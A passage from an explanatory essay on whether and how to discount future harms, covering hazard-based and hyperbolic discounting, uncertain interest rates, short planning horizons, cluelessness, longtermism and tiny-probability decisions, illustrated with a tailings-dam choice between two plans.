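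The weight depends on the planner's beliefs about the hazard rate. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) uses a more flexible distribution, the gamma distribution, which gives a weight of 1/(1 + t/β)^α, where α and β describe those beliefs. Setting α to 1 gives Sozou's result. Fedus and colleagues also consider the case where every rate between zero and k is equally likely, which gives a weight of (1 − exp(−kt))/(kt). At long delays, the weight depends mostly on how much probability the distribution gives to hazard rates close to zero.

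Mintz-Woo tentatively suggests extending a constant rate beyond the period for which planners can assign probabilities. Uncertainty about the hazard rate counts against this, because it means the effective rate should fall over time. That uncertainty also weakens one of Mintz-Woo's arguments for discounting, that the interests of a vast number of future people would otherwise outweigh those of people alive now. At a constant 0.12 per cent, all future years together count for about as much as 833 present years, but with Sozou's weights and the same average hazard, their total weight has no upper limit.

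Fedus and colleagues extended the equivalence between hazard and discounting to uncertain hazards, and tested it in a simple environment called Pathworld. A program chooses one of several paths, where path i takes i² steps and ends in a reward of i. The program learns without hazards, but then faces a hazard rate that the experimenters draw at random before each attempt and do not reveal. A program using hyperbolic weights that matched the distribution of hazards had a mean squared error of 0.002 in valuing the paths, compared with at least 0.566 for programs using a single discount factor.

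The advantage of hyperbolic weights was smaller when the program's beliefs about the hazard were wrong. Assuming twice the true average hazard gave an error of 0.493, and assuming half of it gave 0.814, which is worse than the best single factor in the first test. When the hazards came from a uniform distribution, hyperbolic weights were only slightly better than the best single factor, with an error of 0.235 compared with 0.266. Hyperbolic weights therefore handle uncertainty about the hazard well, but they still need a reasonable estimate of its average.

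### Learning from survival

Surviving for a long time is evidence that the hazard rate is low. With Sozou's weights, the expected hazard after surviving to time t is k/(1 + kt). If k is 5.8 per cent a year and people are still living in the valley in year 40, the planner's estimate falls to about 1.7 per cent a year.

A planner that updates in this way is time-consistent. After surviving to time t, it divides all its original weights by s(t), so its ranking of plans stays the same. Someone who chooses $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30 days, with k at 0.2 a day, should therefore still prefer the $110 on day 30. The weight on a further day's delay is then 7/7.2, or about 0.97, which makes the $110 worth about $107. People who switch to the $100 are behaving as if they had not updated on surviving the past thirty days.

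Dasgupta and Maskin conclude that Sozou's model cannot explain such reversals. They discuss people who plan in February to spend seven hours on their tax return on 1 April instead of eight hours on 15 April, but want to postpone it when April comes. If these people discount only because the task might disappear, for example because Congress repeals the tax, then finding that the task still exists on 1 April should make them discount less and be more determined than before to do it at once.

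Dasgupta and Maskin offer a different explanation, based on uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. A large later reward is attractive partly because it might come early. As time passes without it, an early arrival becomes less likely, which lowers the value of the large reward more than that of a small one due soon. A person may therefore have good reason to switch to the small reward. This explains some reversals without impatience, but it gives no reason to neglect a loss whose date the planner knows.

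Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, criticise Fedus and colleagues for overlooking that choices must depend on how much time has passed. If k is 1, a reward loses half its weight over the first step but only one eleventh of what remains over the tenth, so a program that treats every step as the first does not follow its original plan. This problem does not show up in Pathworld, where the program makes only one choice.

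Broome also objects to discounting because it makes valuations depend on when they are made. At a rate of 1 per cent a year, somebody living before Caesar's wars would give a death in the World Wars, some 2,000 years later, about two billionths of the weight of a death in Caesar's wars. They would conclude that Caesar's wars were worse, which seems absurd today. Broome adds that people in Caesar's time could have known how large the later wars would be and how later people would judge them, in which case the two groups would disagree only because they lived at different dates.

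Mintz-Woo replies that people in different periods know different things. People today know that the World Wars happened, but people in Caesar's time could not even be sure that later generations would exist. This is a good defense of hazard-based discounting. If people in Caesar's time had known that the World Wars would happen, there would have been no chance of an earlier extinction to discount for, and they should have given those deaths full weight. Broome's example is therefore more effective against pure time preference, which would give the deaths less weight even if they were certain.

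### Why the lowest rate comes to dominate

The economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar result for uncertain interest rates. A benefit of 1 in t years is worth exp(−rt) now if money invested today earns a return of r, because that sum would grow to 1 by then. For cases where the future return is unknown, Weitzman proposed averaging the discount factors exp(−rt) instead of the rates.

Suppose the return will be either 1 or 5 per cent for ever, with equal probability. Over 100 years, the discount factors are 0.368 and 0.007. Their average is 0.187, which is equivalent to a constant rate of about 1.7 per cent. Over 400 years, the equivalent constant rate is about 1.2 per cent. The 5 per cent case contributes almost nothing by then, so the average is about half the factor for 1 per cent. This halving adds less to the annual rate over longer periods, so the equivalent constant rate approaches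 1 per cent. At 400 years, the average factor is about 1,500 times as large as the factor for a constant 3 per cent.

Christian Gollier pointed out that equally plausible reasoning leads to the opposite result. A planner can calculate what the project's cost would have grown to if invested, instead of converting the future benefit into a present value. The planner then averages the growth factors exp(rt), so the highest rate dominates.

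| Delay | Rate from averaging discount factors (Weitzman) | Rate from averaging growth factors (Gollier) |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 40 years | 2.3% | 3.7% |
| 100 years | 1.7% | 4.3% |
| 400 years | 1.2% | 4.8% |

The two methods can disagree about the same project. If a project costs 1 now and pays 20 in 100 years, the average present value of its benefit is about 3.7, so it passes Weitzman's test. But investing the 1 instead would yield about 76 on average, so the project fails Gollier's test.

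Gollier and Weitzman (2009), in *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?*, resolved the puzzle together. Both methods ignore the fact that an extra unit of consumption may be worth more in one possible future than in another. Their argument has three steps:

1. If people plan their consumption well, then whatever the return turns out to be, they are indifferent between one more unit now and exp(rt) more units at time t. Otherwise, they could gain by saving more or less.
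2. A project is worthwhile if the expected utility it adds at time t is at least as large as the expected utility it costs now. Both expectations have to count how much an extra unit is worth in each possible future.
3. The planner can use the first step to express everything in present units, as Weitzman did, or in future units, as Gollier did. Either way, it has to adjust the probabilities for the value of an extra unit at that date. The two methods then give the same rate, which declines towards the lowest possible return.

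Logarithmic utility is a standard assumption under which each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. With it, people consume the same amount now whatever the return, so an extra unit now is equally valuable in both cases and Weitzman's original formula is correct. Gollier's method, however, needs a large correction. If the return is 5 per cent, people in 100 years are so rich that an extra unit is worth little to them, which lowers the adjusted probability of this case from 50 to 1.8 per cent. The average growth factor falls from about 76 to 5.3, so the project that pays 20 passes both tests.

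Gollier and Weitzman assume that the true return becomes known immediately after the decision and never changes. They defend the model for its clarity, not its realism. A planner could also struggle to decide which rates are possible. Adding a 1 per cent chance that the return will be zero roughly doubles the weight on a benefit in 400 years, so the result can depend heavily on an unlikely case whose probability nobody can estimate well.

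If 1 and 5 per cent are possible hazard rates instead of returns, this debate doesn't affect Weitzman's averages. The chance that people will still be in the valley is the average of the two survival probabilities, so a planner who is unsure of the hazard should discount a distant loss at less than the average hazard rate.

### Discounting when the planner is averse to risk

Moghimi and colleagues also examined how hyperbolic weights affect risk-averse planners. In their example, an agent on a grid chooses one of six targets, which differ in how soon the payoff arrives and how much it varies. The agent either maximises expected value or uses a measure that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. The table shows its best choice in each case. Where a target has two possible payoffs, they are equally likely.

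| Agent | Geometric weights, factor 0.8 | Hyperbolic weights, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | Step 3: 70 or 0 | Step 1: 40 or 0 |
| Moderately risk-averse | Step 5: 40 or 10 | Step 9: 70 or 20 |
| Strongly risk-averse | Step 7: 20 for certain | Step 11: 40 or 30 |

Hyperbolic weights fall faster than geometric ones at first and more slowly afterwards, so they make the risk-neutral agent choose an earlier target and both risk-averse agents choose later ones. The risk-neutral agent compares an average of 20 at step 1 with 35 at step 3. Waiting two steps keeps 64 per cent of the value under geometric weights but only 50 per cent under hyperbolic ones, so the wait is worthwhile only under geometric weights.

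The moderately risk-averse agent cares mostly about the worst outcome, which is 10 at step 5 and 20 at step 9. Waiting the extra four steps keeps 41 per cent of the value under geometric weights and 60 per cent under hyperbolic ones, so waiting for a worst outcome of 20 instead of 10 is worthwhile only under hyperbolic weights.

This is one constructed example, and its two sets of weights correspond to different average hazard rates, about 0.22 per step for a factor of 0.8 and 1 for k = 1. Part of the difference may therefore come from how strongly the agent discounts, and not only from how its weights change with time.

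For a risk-averse planner, discounting a loss is also not equivalent to allowing for the chance that it never arrives. Sozou derived the equivalence for a risk-neutral recipient. Moghimi and colleagues value an uncertain result G at −(1/β)·ln E[exp(−βG)], with β = 0.5 for the moderately risk-averse agent. If a loss of 40 has a 90 per cent chance of never arriving, discounting for that chance treats it as a certain loss of 4. Under this agent's formula, however, a 10 per cent chance of losing 40 is as bad as a certain loss of about 35. To take its attitude to risk into account, the planner has to list the possible outcomes with their probabilities, as Broome recommends.

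## Discounting for what cannot be predicted

A planner may accept that a harm could arrive in year 40 but distrust any forecast that far ahead. Computer scientists have shown that someone with poor information can get better results by planning only a short way ahead, even if they care about the distant future. This is probably the strongest formal argument for neglecting later outcomes, but it supports short planning only as a general habit. A planner needs a further argument to ignore a particular loss it already knows about.

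### Why a shorter horizon can give better plans

*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studies a planner that learns how its environment works from a limited number of observations. The planner estimates how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, then picks the policy (a rule giving an action for every state) that would be best if those estimates were exactly right. It can use any discount factor γ to compute the policy, but the policy's score depends on the true discount factor, which is fixed. The planner often scores better when it plans with a γ well below the true one.

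The reason is overfitting. If a planner compares many policies using a few observations, the one that looks best may owe its position to chance, and the more policies it compares, the more likely this is. Jiang and colleagues proved that a longer planning horizon increases the number of policies in the running. They fixed the rewards and counted the policies that could be best under some set of transition probabilities:

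- If γ is 0, only one policy can be best, which is to take the highest immediate reward in every state (assuming no ties).
- Raising γ never removes a policy from the set. A policy that is best for an impatient planner is also best for a more patient one in a slower version of the same environment, where each state sometimes repeats before anything changes.
- As γ approaches 1, the set grows to at least |A|^(|S| − 2) policies, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. With two actions and ten states, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

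The planning loss is the most that the planner can lose, from any starting state, by following its chosen policy instead of the truly best one. Let H be the true horizon, 1/(1 − γ) for the true factor, and let h be the planning horizon, calculated the same way from the planner's own γ. With probability at least 1 − δ,

planning loss ≤ R·(H − h) + 2R·h²·√( ln(2|S||A||Π|/δ) / 2n )

Here R is the largest reward possible in one step, |Π| is the number of policies being considered, and n is the number of times the planner has observed each action in each state. The term R·(H − h) accounts for the reward lost by planning less far ahead than the true horizon. The rest accounts for the loss from errors in the estimates, which grows with the square of the planning horizon and shrinks as the planner collects more data. The bound is therefore usually lowest at an intermediate horizon, which gets longer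 as n increases.

The formula explains the direction of the effect better than its size. With ten states, two actions, ten observations of each action in each state and 95 per cent confidence, the bound exceeds H·R at every planning horizon, although no policy could lose more than H·R. The evidence that the effect matters in practice comes from experiments.

Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with ten states and two actions. The true discount factor γ was 0.99, a horizon of 100 steps. The planner learned from 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of ten random actions each. Averaged over the environments, the best γ for planning rose with the amount of data but stayed below about 0.65, a horizon of less than three steps. Planners can find a good γ without knowing the true environment by using cross-validation, which tests each candidate on data held back from the estimates. This gave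 results close to those of the best fixed γ at every amount of data.

A similar effect appeared when a program had an accurate model but could not search it completely. In RockSample, a standard test problem whose episodes usually last hundreds of steps, the program estimated the value of its next move by simulating 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 sequences of moves. It always did best at an intermediate search depth, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations.

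The random environments favoured short planning. Each action led to one of five randomly chosen states, so the effects of an early choice probably faded within a few steps. Average rewards lay between 0 and 1, so no choice led to anything like a loss of 1,000 forty steps later.

### Planning with a partial view

Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, split the planning loss into bias and variance. Bias is what a planner with a perfect model would lose by looking only a short way ahead, and variance is the further loss from errors in the model. They measure both against the Blackwell discount factor, above which raising the discount factor no longer changes the best policy. A planner that uses a higher factor gains nothing and is exposed to more estimation error.

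The bias depends on how much the planner's actions matter. Let δ now stand for the largest difference that the choice between the short-sighted and the far-sighted action makes to the probabilities of the next state. It runs from 0, for no influence, to 2. Let κ be the largest difference in value between any two states, and γ_B the Blackwell factor. Then

bias ≤ (δ/2)·κ·(γ_B − γ) / [(1 − γ_B)(1 − γ_B(1 − δ/2))]

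If actions have no influence on later states, the bias is zero and the planner can safely consider immediate rewards alone. Everything later is then a background risk, which cancels out of the comparison. Plan A differs because its δ is small but its κ is large. Choosing it moves 2 per cent of the probability from "no loss" to "loss", so δ is 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04. The two states differ in value by 1,000, so κ is 1,000 and the expected loss is (δ/2)·κ = 20.

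Most real planners see only part of the state they are in. Lefebvre and Durand prove that such a planner has no more influence over what it observes next than a planner that sees everything has over the next true state. It should therefore often lose less reward by planning over a short horizon. They tested this on 10,000 random environments with ten states, which they merged into eight, six, four, two or one observable states. The Blackwell factor tended to fall as the planner saw less. When all ten states were merged into one, the best policy was to take the highest immediate reward.

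In another experiment, 150 agents were trained to balance a pole on a moving cart, with five discount factors and three levels of sensor noise. Without noise, the agents with the longest horizon did best. With moderate noise, agents with shorter horizons could do better, and with heavy noise none of the agents learned the task.

The experiment with merged states leaves out how a planner's earlier actions affect the hidden state, which is important for dams. It gives every hidden state behind an observation the same fixed probability, so a policy that slowly makes the hidden state worse does no later harm in the merged model, although it would in the original environment. The inside of a tailings dam is partly hidden, and how the dam was built and drained affects its condition decades later. A finding that planners who see little should look less far ahead is therefore hard to apply to tailings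 dams.

### From a general rule to a known loss

Jiang and colleagues score every policy with the true discount factor, so rewards far in the future keep their full weight in the score. A short planning horizon is useful only because it leads to a better score when there is little data. If the planner has good information about a particular later loss, ignoring that loss makes the score worse.

The planner in the numerical example can plan its ordinary business ten years ahead, where its forecasts are reasonable, and separately subtract 20 from the value of any plan that carries the 2 per cent risk. It does not need a detailed model of the next forty years to do this. Lefebvre and Durand similarly observe that a few states can be enough to make the Blackwell factor very high. They suggest letting the discount factor vary between states, so that a planner could look far ahead only where it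 needs to.

The planner could also adjust the estimate itself for its unreliability. Suppose the difference in later effects between plans like these has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5, and the planner measures this difference with a standard error of σ. If the differences and the measurement errors are both normally distributed, the planner should multiply the measured difference by 25/(25 + σ²).

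| Standard error of the measurement | Weight on the measured loss of 20 | Adjusted loss | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.86 | 17.2 | B |
| 5 | 0.50 | 10 | B |
| 15 | 0.10 | 2 | Equal |
| 20 | 0.06 | 1.2 | A |

Poor evidence can therefore justify choosing Plan A. But the weight in the table depends on how good the measurement is, not on when the loss occurs, so an equally poor estimate of next year's loss needs the same correction. The correction also assumes that, before anyone measured them, Plan A's later effects were as likely to be good as bad. This is an odd assumption about a dam, because the dam might fail and no opposite event could bring a matching benefit.

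### Effects that nobody can foresee

Philosophers raise a broader version of this worry that applies even to trivial choices. In 2000 James Lenman argued that people are almost entirely ignorant of the consequences of what they do, and that this is a serious problem for any theory that judges acts by their consequences. Greaves's *Cluelessness* gives the example of someone who helps an old lady across the road. This slightly changes the timing of both their journeys, which delays other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and even a short delay changes which child they conceive. The helper has then contributed to everything that child does and all that follows from it.

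One reply is that an act's effects fade over time. G. E. Moore suggested this in 1903 and J. J. C. Smart endorsed it in 1973. Greaves rejects it because the number of people whose identity depends on the original act grows with every generation. Another reply is that the good and bad effects will roughly cancel, but the sum of many independent effects tends to move further from zero as their number grows. If each effect is worth +1 or −1 with equal probability, the total is typically about 8 away from zero after 100 effects and about 80 away after 10,000. The unforeseen effects of helping the old lady, whether good or bad overall, are therefore almost certain to be larger than the benefit to her.

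Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50 per cent confident that one act will *actually* have better consequences than another. People can still compare the acts' expected values. Helping an old lady might lead to the birth of a tyrant, and walking past her to the birth of a great doctor, but as far as anyone can tell, the reverse is just as likely. If the difference in value between the two lives is X, these possibilities contribute 0.5X − 0.5X = 0 to the comparison, however large X is.

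Lenman objects that this reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence does not favour any of them. The principle can give the same possibility different probabilities, depending on how the possibilities are divided. Someone who knows nothing about a book's colour could give red a probability of one half by dividing the possibilities into "red" and "not red", or one tenth by listing ten colours. Greaves thinks this is much less of a problem for the old lady. The hypotheses "helping leads to the tyrant" and "walking past leads to the tyrant" are symmetrical, and someone who gave the first a probability of 0.9 without any evidence would clearly be making a mistake.

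This reply does not remove the loss under Plan A, because nobody has reason to think that Plan B is equally likely to cause a dam failure. Greaves counts an effect as foreseeable if the choice changes its probability in a definite way, even if the effect is very unlikely under every option. The dam failure meets this definition because its probability is 2 per cent under Plan A and zero under Plan B. The planner can treat the unknown effects of both plans as cancelling out and still count the 20.

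### When there are reasons on both sides

Greaves accepts that symmetry does not settle every case. In "complex" cluelessness, someone has specific reasons to expect an act to have good long-run effects and other specific reasons to expect bad ones, but no clear way to weigh them. The possibilities are not symmetric, so the principle of indifference does not apply. Greaves considers this a real problem, especially for people deciding which charities do the most good. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is therefore a bigger problem than Greaves believes.

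Plan A could have complex effects as well. Its higher yield might pay for a school whose pupils later make the region richer, or it might draw more families onto land that floods. Plan B leads by 18, so Plan A would be the better choice if these effects added more than 18 to its expected value. A planner who cannot say whether their net effect is +30 or −30 may reasonably doubt that Plan B is better.

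That doubt does not favour Plan A. A planner who is too uncertain to rely on a difference of 18 cannot rely on Plan A's advantage of 2 in early yield either. To justify Plan A on these grounds, the planner would have to show that the unknown benefits are larger than the unknown harms, and would then no longer be clueless about them. The complex effects of building a dam also do not make it less likely to fail, so the planner should still count the known loss.

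### The washout argument

In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, Schwitzgebel (2023) offers three arguments that decisions should give no weight to their expected effects more than a billion years from now. He is arguing against longtermism, the view that effects on the very distant future should strongly influence what people do today.

The first is about infinity. If the universe lasts forever, almost every act may have infinitely many good and bad effects. A donation worth m then has a total value of m + ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. Even a 0.1 per cent chance of such a universe makes the donation's expected value undefined.

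Wilkinson (2022), in *The unexpected value of the future*, shows that a similar problem can arise without any infinite outcome. In the Pasadena game, the player receives 2 with probability 1/2, −2 with probability 1/4, 8/3 with probability 1/8, and so on. The expected value is the sum 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, which can come to any total, depending on the order of the terms. Wilkinson argues that the value of humanity's future may have a similar distribution, because after some date, perhaps 1,000 or a billion years away, people have no informative evidence about what will happen.

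Taken literally, these arguments would rule out comparing any two options, even two that differ only in what happens tomorrow. This is a reason to repair the theory or limit its scope. Wilkinson proposes an extension of expected value theory that can still rank the options. It would be odd to keep the comparison of 10 with 8 and drop only the loss in year 40, which comes long before any date when the evidence runs out.

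Schwitzgebel's second argument is that people can invent equally plausible stories with opposite conclusions. Suppose a nuclear war has a 5 per cent chance of destroying humanity, but would otherwise frighten the survivors into reducing the risk of extinction from 2 to 1.9 per cent a century. Humanity's chance of surviving 10,000 years is then 14.0 per cent with the war and 13.3 per cent without it. Schwitzgebel thinks nobody has a good way to tell which of these stories is right, so none of them, including this one, should guide a decision. The risk of a dam failure is different because engineers can examine the ground and look at how often similar dams have failed.

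According to the third argument, people can identify acts with good long-run effects, but those effects are unlikely to last. If an act has a 50 per cent chance of losing its intended effect in each century, the chance that the effect survives a billion years is 1 in 2^10,000,000. Even if the chance of losing it were only 1 per cent every million years, the effect would have a 0.004 per cent chance of lasting that long.

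These numbers matter much less over forty years. Schwitzgebel accepts that some present acts may have predictable effects in a thousand years, and he supports action on climate change partly for that reason. He thinks effects become too unpredictable to count somewhere between a thousand and a billion years from now.

### Tarsney's model

*The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (Tarsney, 2023) uses a mathematical model to test whether unpredictability defeats longtermism. It compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would yield about 10,000 quality-adjusted life years, each equal to one year of life in full health. Research to prevent pandemics would very slightly raise the chance that civilisation survives the next thousand years.

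The benefit of survival lasts only until some outside event cancels it. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the article describes these as "exogenous nullifying events" of two types. A negative event destroys civilisation later anyway, so the earlier rescue no longer makes a difference. A positive event brings about the good state even if the earlier effort failed. If such events occur at a constant rate r, the expected value of the research is roughly

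p·∫ V(t)·exp(−rt) dt

Here p is the increase in the probability of survival and V(t) is how much better the surviving civilisation is in year t than the alternative. The factor exp(−rt) has the same form as the discount for a constant hazard rate.

Most of Tarsney's figures are deliberately unfavourable to longtermism. He calculates that $1 million buys about 20,000 hours of work, or two trillionths of all the work that humanity will do in the next thousand years. He then sets p at a hundredth of this share, 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. In one version of the model, civilisation eventually spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light, so its resources grow with the cube of time. In another, its size stays constant.

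With expansion into space, the research has the higher expected value if r is below about 0.000135 a year, which means an average wait of roughly 7,400 years for a cancelling event. This condition is demanding, since the most pessimistic estimate of extinction risk that Tarsney found in the academic literature, an even chance of surviving this century, corresponds to a rate about fifty times as high. Without expansion, if the population stayed at ten billion and each year of a person's life counted as one unit, the research would gain only 0.0002 units a year, so its effect would have to last an average of 50 million years to match the health programme.

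Uncertainty about r strengthens the case for longtermism. With cubic growth, the integral is roughly proportional to 1/r⁴, so a rate ten times lower makes the research 10,000 times as valuable. A 1 per cent chance of the lower rate would therefore add 100 times the expected value originally estimated. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism is strong for someone who simply maximises expected value, but that it may depend on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs.

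The next table applies the rates from these arguments to Plan A, as though its later loss could wash out in the same way.

| Assumed rate at which effects wash out | Weight after 40 years | Weight after 1,000 years | Value of Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every million years | 1.00 | 1.00 | −10 |
| 0.0135% a year, Tarsney's threshold | 0.99 | 0.87 | −9.9 |
| 50% a century | 0.76 | 0.001 | −5.2 |
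| 5.8% a year, at which the plans are equal | 0.10 | almost 0 | 8 |

Plan B is better by a wide margin at every rate that these philosophers consider.

Some physical changes are also far more predictable than social ones. Tarsney observes that someone who buries a corrosion-resistant object deep underground can be fairly confident that it will still be there in a million years. He gives this as an example of a lasting effect that doesn't matter, but mining waste and nuclear waste can also stay where people put them for a very long time, and their effects may matter a great deal.

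The evidence on human forecasting is less encouraging, but limited. Schwitzgebel cites research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which found that the accuracy of expert political and economic forecasts declined towards chance over five to ten years. Tarsney points out that the forecasts in Tetlock's data remained significantly better than chance. He knows of no collection of forecasts for periods longer than a century that could be used to measure accuracy. The accuracy of political forecasts is also a poor guide to how accurately an engineer can estimate a dam's failure rate, because that estimate doesn't depend on knowing who will be in government.

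### Ignoring very small probabilities

Tarsney's result raises the question whether a planner should let tiny probabilities influence its choice at all. The philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have proposed ignoring outcomes whose probability falls below some threshold. Monton named this Nicolausian discounting, after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested something similar in a letter. A planner that followed this rule would not sacrifice a definite good for a one-in-a-trillion chance of something enormous.

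*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) shows that the simple form of the rule, ignoring any outcome whose probability falls below a threshold, does not work, because an outcome's probability depends on how finely the planner describes it. A guaranteed year of happy life can also be described as a trillion slightly different possible years, each with a tiny probability. If the threshold is one in a billion, the planner counts the year under the first description and ignores it under the second.

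The same problem arises with Plan A's loss. Suppose the planner ignores probabilities below one in 10,000. A 2 per cent chance of failure in year 40 is well above this, but if the dam is equally likely to fail on any day of that year, the chance for each day is about one in 18,000. A planner who lists the days separately would therefore ignore the whole risk. The simple rule also gives the planner no reason to accept a free repair that would prevent a failure on one of those days, although the repair can only make things better.

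Someone also has to decide whose risks to add together. If 1,000 mines each have a dam with a one in 10,000 chance of failing, and the threshold is one in 1,000, every owner can ignore its own dam. But if the dams fail independently, there is almost a 10 per cent chance that at least one of them will, so a regulator responsible for all the mines has to take the risk into account.

Beckstead and Thomas offer a better version, which they call tail discounting. The planner sets a threshold ε and orders the outcomes from worst to best. An outcome is in the lower tail if the chance of that outcome or a worse one is at most ε, and the upper tail works the same way. The planner ignores the tails except to break ties. Because tail discounting depends on the order of the outcomes, splitting a failure into separate outcomes by the day it happens no longer removes the whole loss.

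Tail discounting still makes too much depend on whether a risk is just above or just below the threshold. Suppose ε is 1 per cent and a failure would cost 1,000. At a risk of 1.01 per cent, the planner counts an expected loss of 10.1, but at 0.99 per cent it counts nothing. It would therefore pay up to 10.1 for a repair that reduces the real expected loss by only 0.2, and nothing to reduce the risk further. Beckstead and Thomas give a more extreme example, in which a chance just below the threshold that an astronomical number of people suffer for a year is no worse than a chance just above it that one person suffers for an hour.

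### Timidity and recklessness

The difficulty is not limited to thresholds. Beckstead and Thomas imagine someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and reduces its probability by only a tenth of a per cent, so each looks like an improvement. After 50,000 swaps, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and will almost certainly die at once.

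Any theory about how to value such gambles has to accept one of three unattractive conclusions:

- A reckless theory accepts the whole series. For any certain benefit and any probability, however small, some prize is large enough to make the gamble better.
- A timid theory rejects an exchange at some point, however much larger the new prize is and however small the added risk.
- A non-transitive theory holds that each ticket is better than the one before but denies that the last is better than the first.

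Expected value theory is reckless if there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be, and timid if there is a limit. Risk aversion does not necessarily avoid this dilemma. Buchak's theory gives a small probability less weight than expected value theory does, but a large enough prize can still make up for the lower weight.

The same dilemma arises for harms. A reckless planner would accept a certain 1,000 years of suffering to avoid a one in a trillion chance of a sufficiently longer period. Past some point, a timid planner would accept any increase in the size of a disaster in return for a slight reduction in its probability. If it is timid because it limits how bad total suffering can be, it can also make bizarre choices at ordinary probabilities. For example, if a coin toss leads to mass suffering on heads and a pleasant result on tails, the planner might let 10⁸⁰ people suffer on heads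 instead of 10¹⁰ so that one person gets a second enjoyable day on tails. Beckstead and Thomas think their arguments are especially strong against timidity about harms, but they do not claim that recklessness is acceptable.

The choice between Plan A and Plan B does not depend on how this dilemma is resolved. A reckless planner counts the loss of 1,000 in full and chooses Plan B. A timid planner limits how bad a loss can be, which works like the cap on losses for an owner with few assets, and Plan A is better only if that limit is below 100. A planner that ignores small probabilities would disregard the loss only if its threshold were at least one in fifty, and it would then also have little reason to insure a house against fire.

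## Time preference and harms to later generations

Suppose the planner knows that the chance of the loss under Plan A is 2 per cent, that people will still be living in the valley in year 40, and that nobody will be able to prevent a failure before then. The only remaining reason to give the loss less weight is that it comes later. That reason may be stronger when a person neglects their own old age than when a planner neglects year 40, because the planner's neglect harms other people.

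### One person's own future

Many economists and decision theorists hold that being rational only means choosing well by one's own objective. On this view, someone who cares less about pleasures the later they come can be perfectly rational. The economist Tyler Cowen partly defends this view in Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across generations* (2019). He accepts that preferring earlier benefits may have no justification, but says that supporting the New York Knicks has none either. A theory that measures how well people's lives go by whether they get what they want has to count both preferences.

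The philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that a difference in time alone gives no one a reason to care more about one part of their life than another. Frank Ramsey, a mathematician and philosopher, called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" in 1928 and blamed it on a weak imagination. He may have been less sure in private. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, cite another of his writings, in which he compared his picture of the world to a drawing in perspective. He applied this perspective to time as well as space, and thought the eventual death of everything had almost no present value.

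Parfit challenged the view that rationality places no limits on what people care about. He imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday, although he knows that the agony will hurt as much as it would on any other day. He makes no factual mistake and his preferences are consistent, but most people would call them irrational. If they are right, rationality does limit what people can care about, and a preference for earlier benefits needs a better justification than the fact that people have it.

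One possible justification for discounting one's own future is that people change. Someone may share fewer memories, plans and traits with the person they will be in forty years than with the person they will be next week. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, considers this roughly the best justification, but argues that the standard version supports only a form of discounting that other people could exploit. Even a repaired version would not justify the planner in discounting harms to the people in the valley, because they are not the planner's future selves.

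Discounting can also lead to regret. Greaves describes Ben, who gives each future day 60 per cent less weight than the day before, but gives the present and all past days equal weight. On Monday, Ben can choose one doughnut on Tuesday (weighted at 0.4) or two on Wednesday (weighted at 0.32 in total). He chooses one, but by Wednesday he gives both days full weight and wishes he had chosen two, as he could have predicted on Monday. Unlike the planner with a moving window, Ben never wants to change his plan while he still can, so this is arguably a milder fault. A planner that also discounted only the future, at a rate of 7 per cent, would choose Plan A in year 0, but in year 40, before learning whether the dam would fail, it would judge Plan A to be worth −10.

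### Whether an exponential discounter can care about the far future

In the LessWrong post *Rationalists don't care about the future*, PhilGoetz (2011) argued that anyone who discounts exponentially, meaning at a constant rate, must neglect the distant future, however much value it could contain. If each region of space can hold only a limited amount of value and nothing travels faster than light, the value a civilisation can reach grows at most as a power of time, such as t² or t³, and exponential discounting eventually outpaces that growth.

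The calculation has four steps:

1. Treat the galaxy as a flat disc 100,000 light years across, with 100 billion stars that are densest at the centre. A civilisation that spreads from the centre at the speed of light reaches about 120t² stars in t years, ignoring the lower density further out.
2. Assume that the value it produces each year is proportional to the number of stars it has reached.
3. Halve the weight on value every ten years, because investments roughly double in that time. The weight is then exp(−at), where a is about 0.069.
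4. Add up the discounted value. The total is ∫120t²·exp(−at) dt = 240/a³, and the share that comes after year T is exp(−aT)·(1 + aT + (aT)²/2).

PhilGoetz calculated that nearly 97 per cent of the value would come in the first ten years, but a commenter showed that the correct figure was about 3 per cent. The correct formula still supports a weaker version of the claim, because half of the value comes in the first 39 years and 99 per cent in the first 121. Everything after the first thousand years adds about 2 parts in 10²⁷.

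The conclusion would not follow if value could grow exponentially at a rate above the discount rate, for example if new knowledge kept multiplying the value each star could support. PhilGoetz also considered minds that run 100 times as fast and discount by time as they experience it. For these minds, almost all the value would come within ten calendar years. Another commenter, Carl Shulman, pointed out that such a mind could put itself into storage while machines settled the galaxy, and wake up without having experienced any delay.

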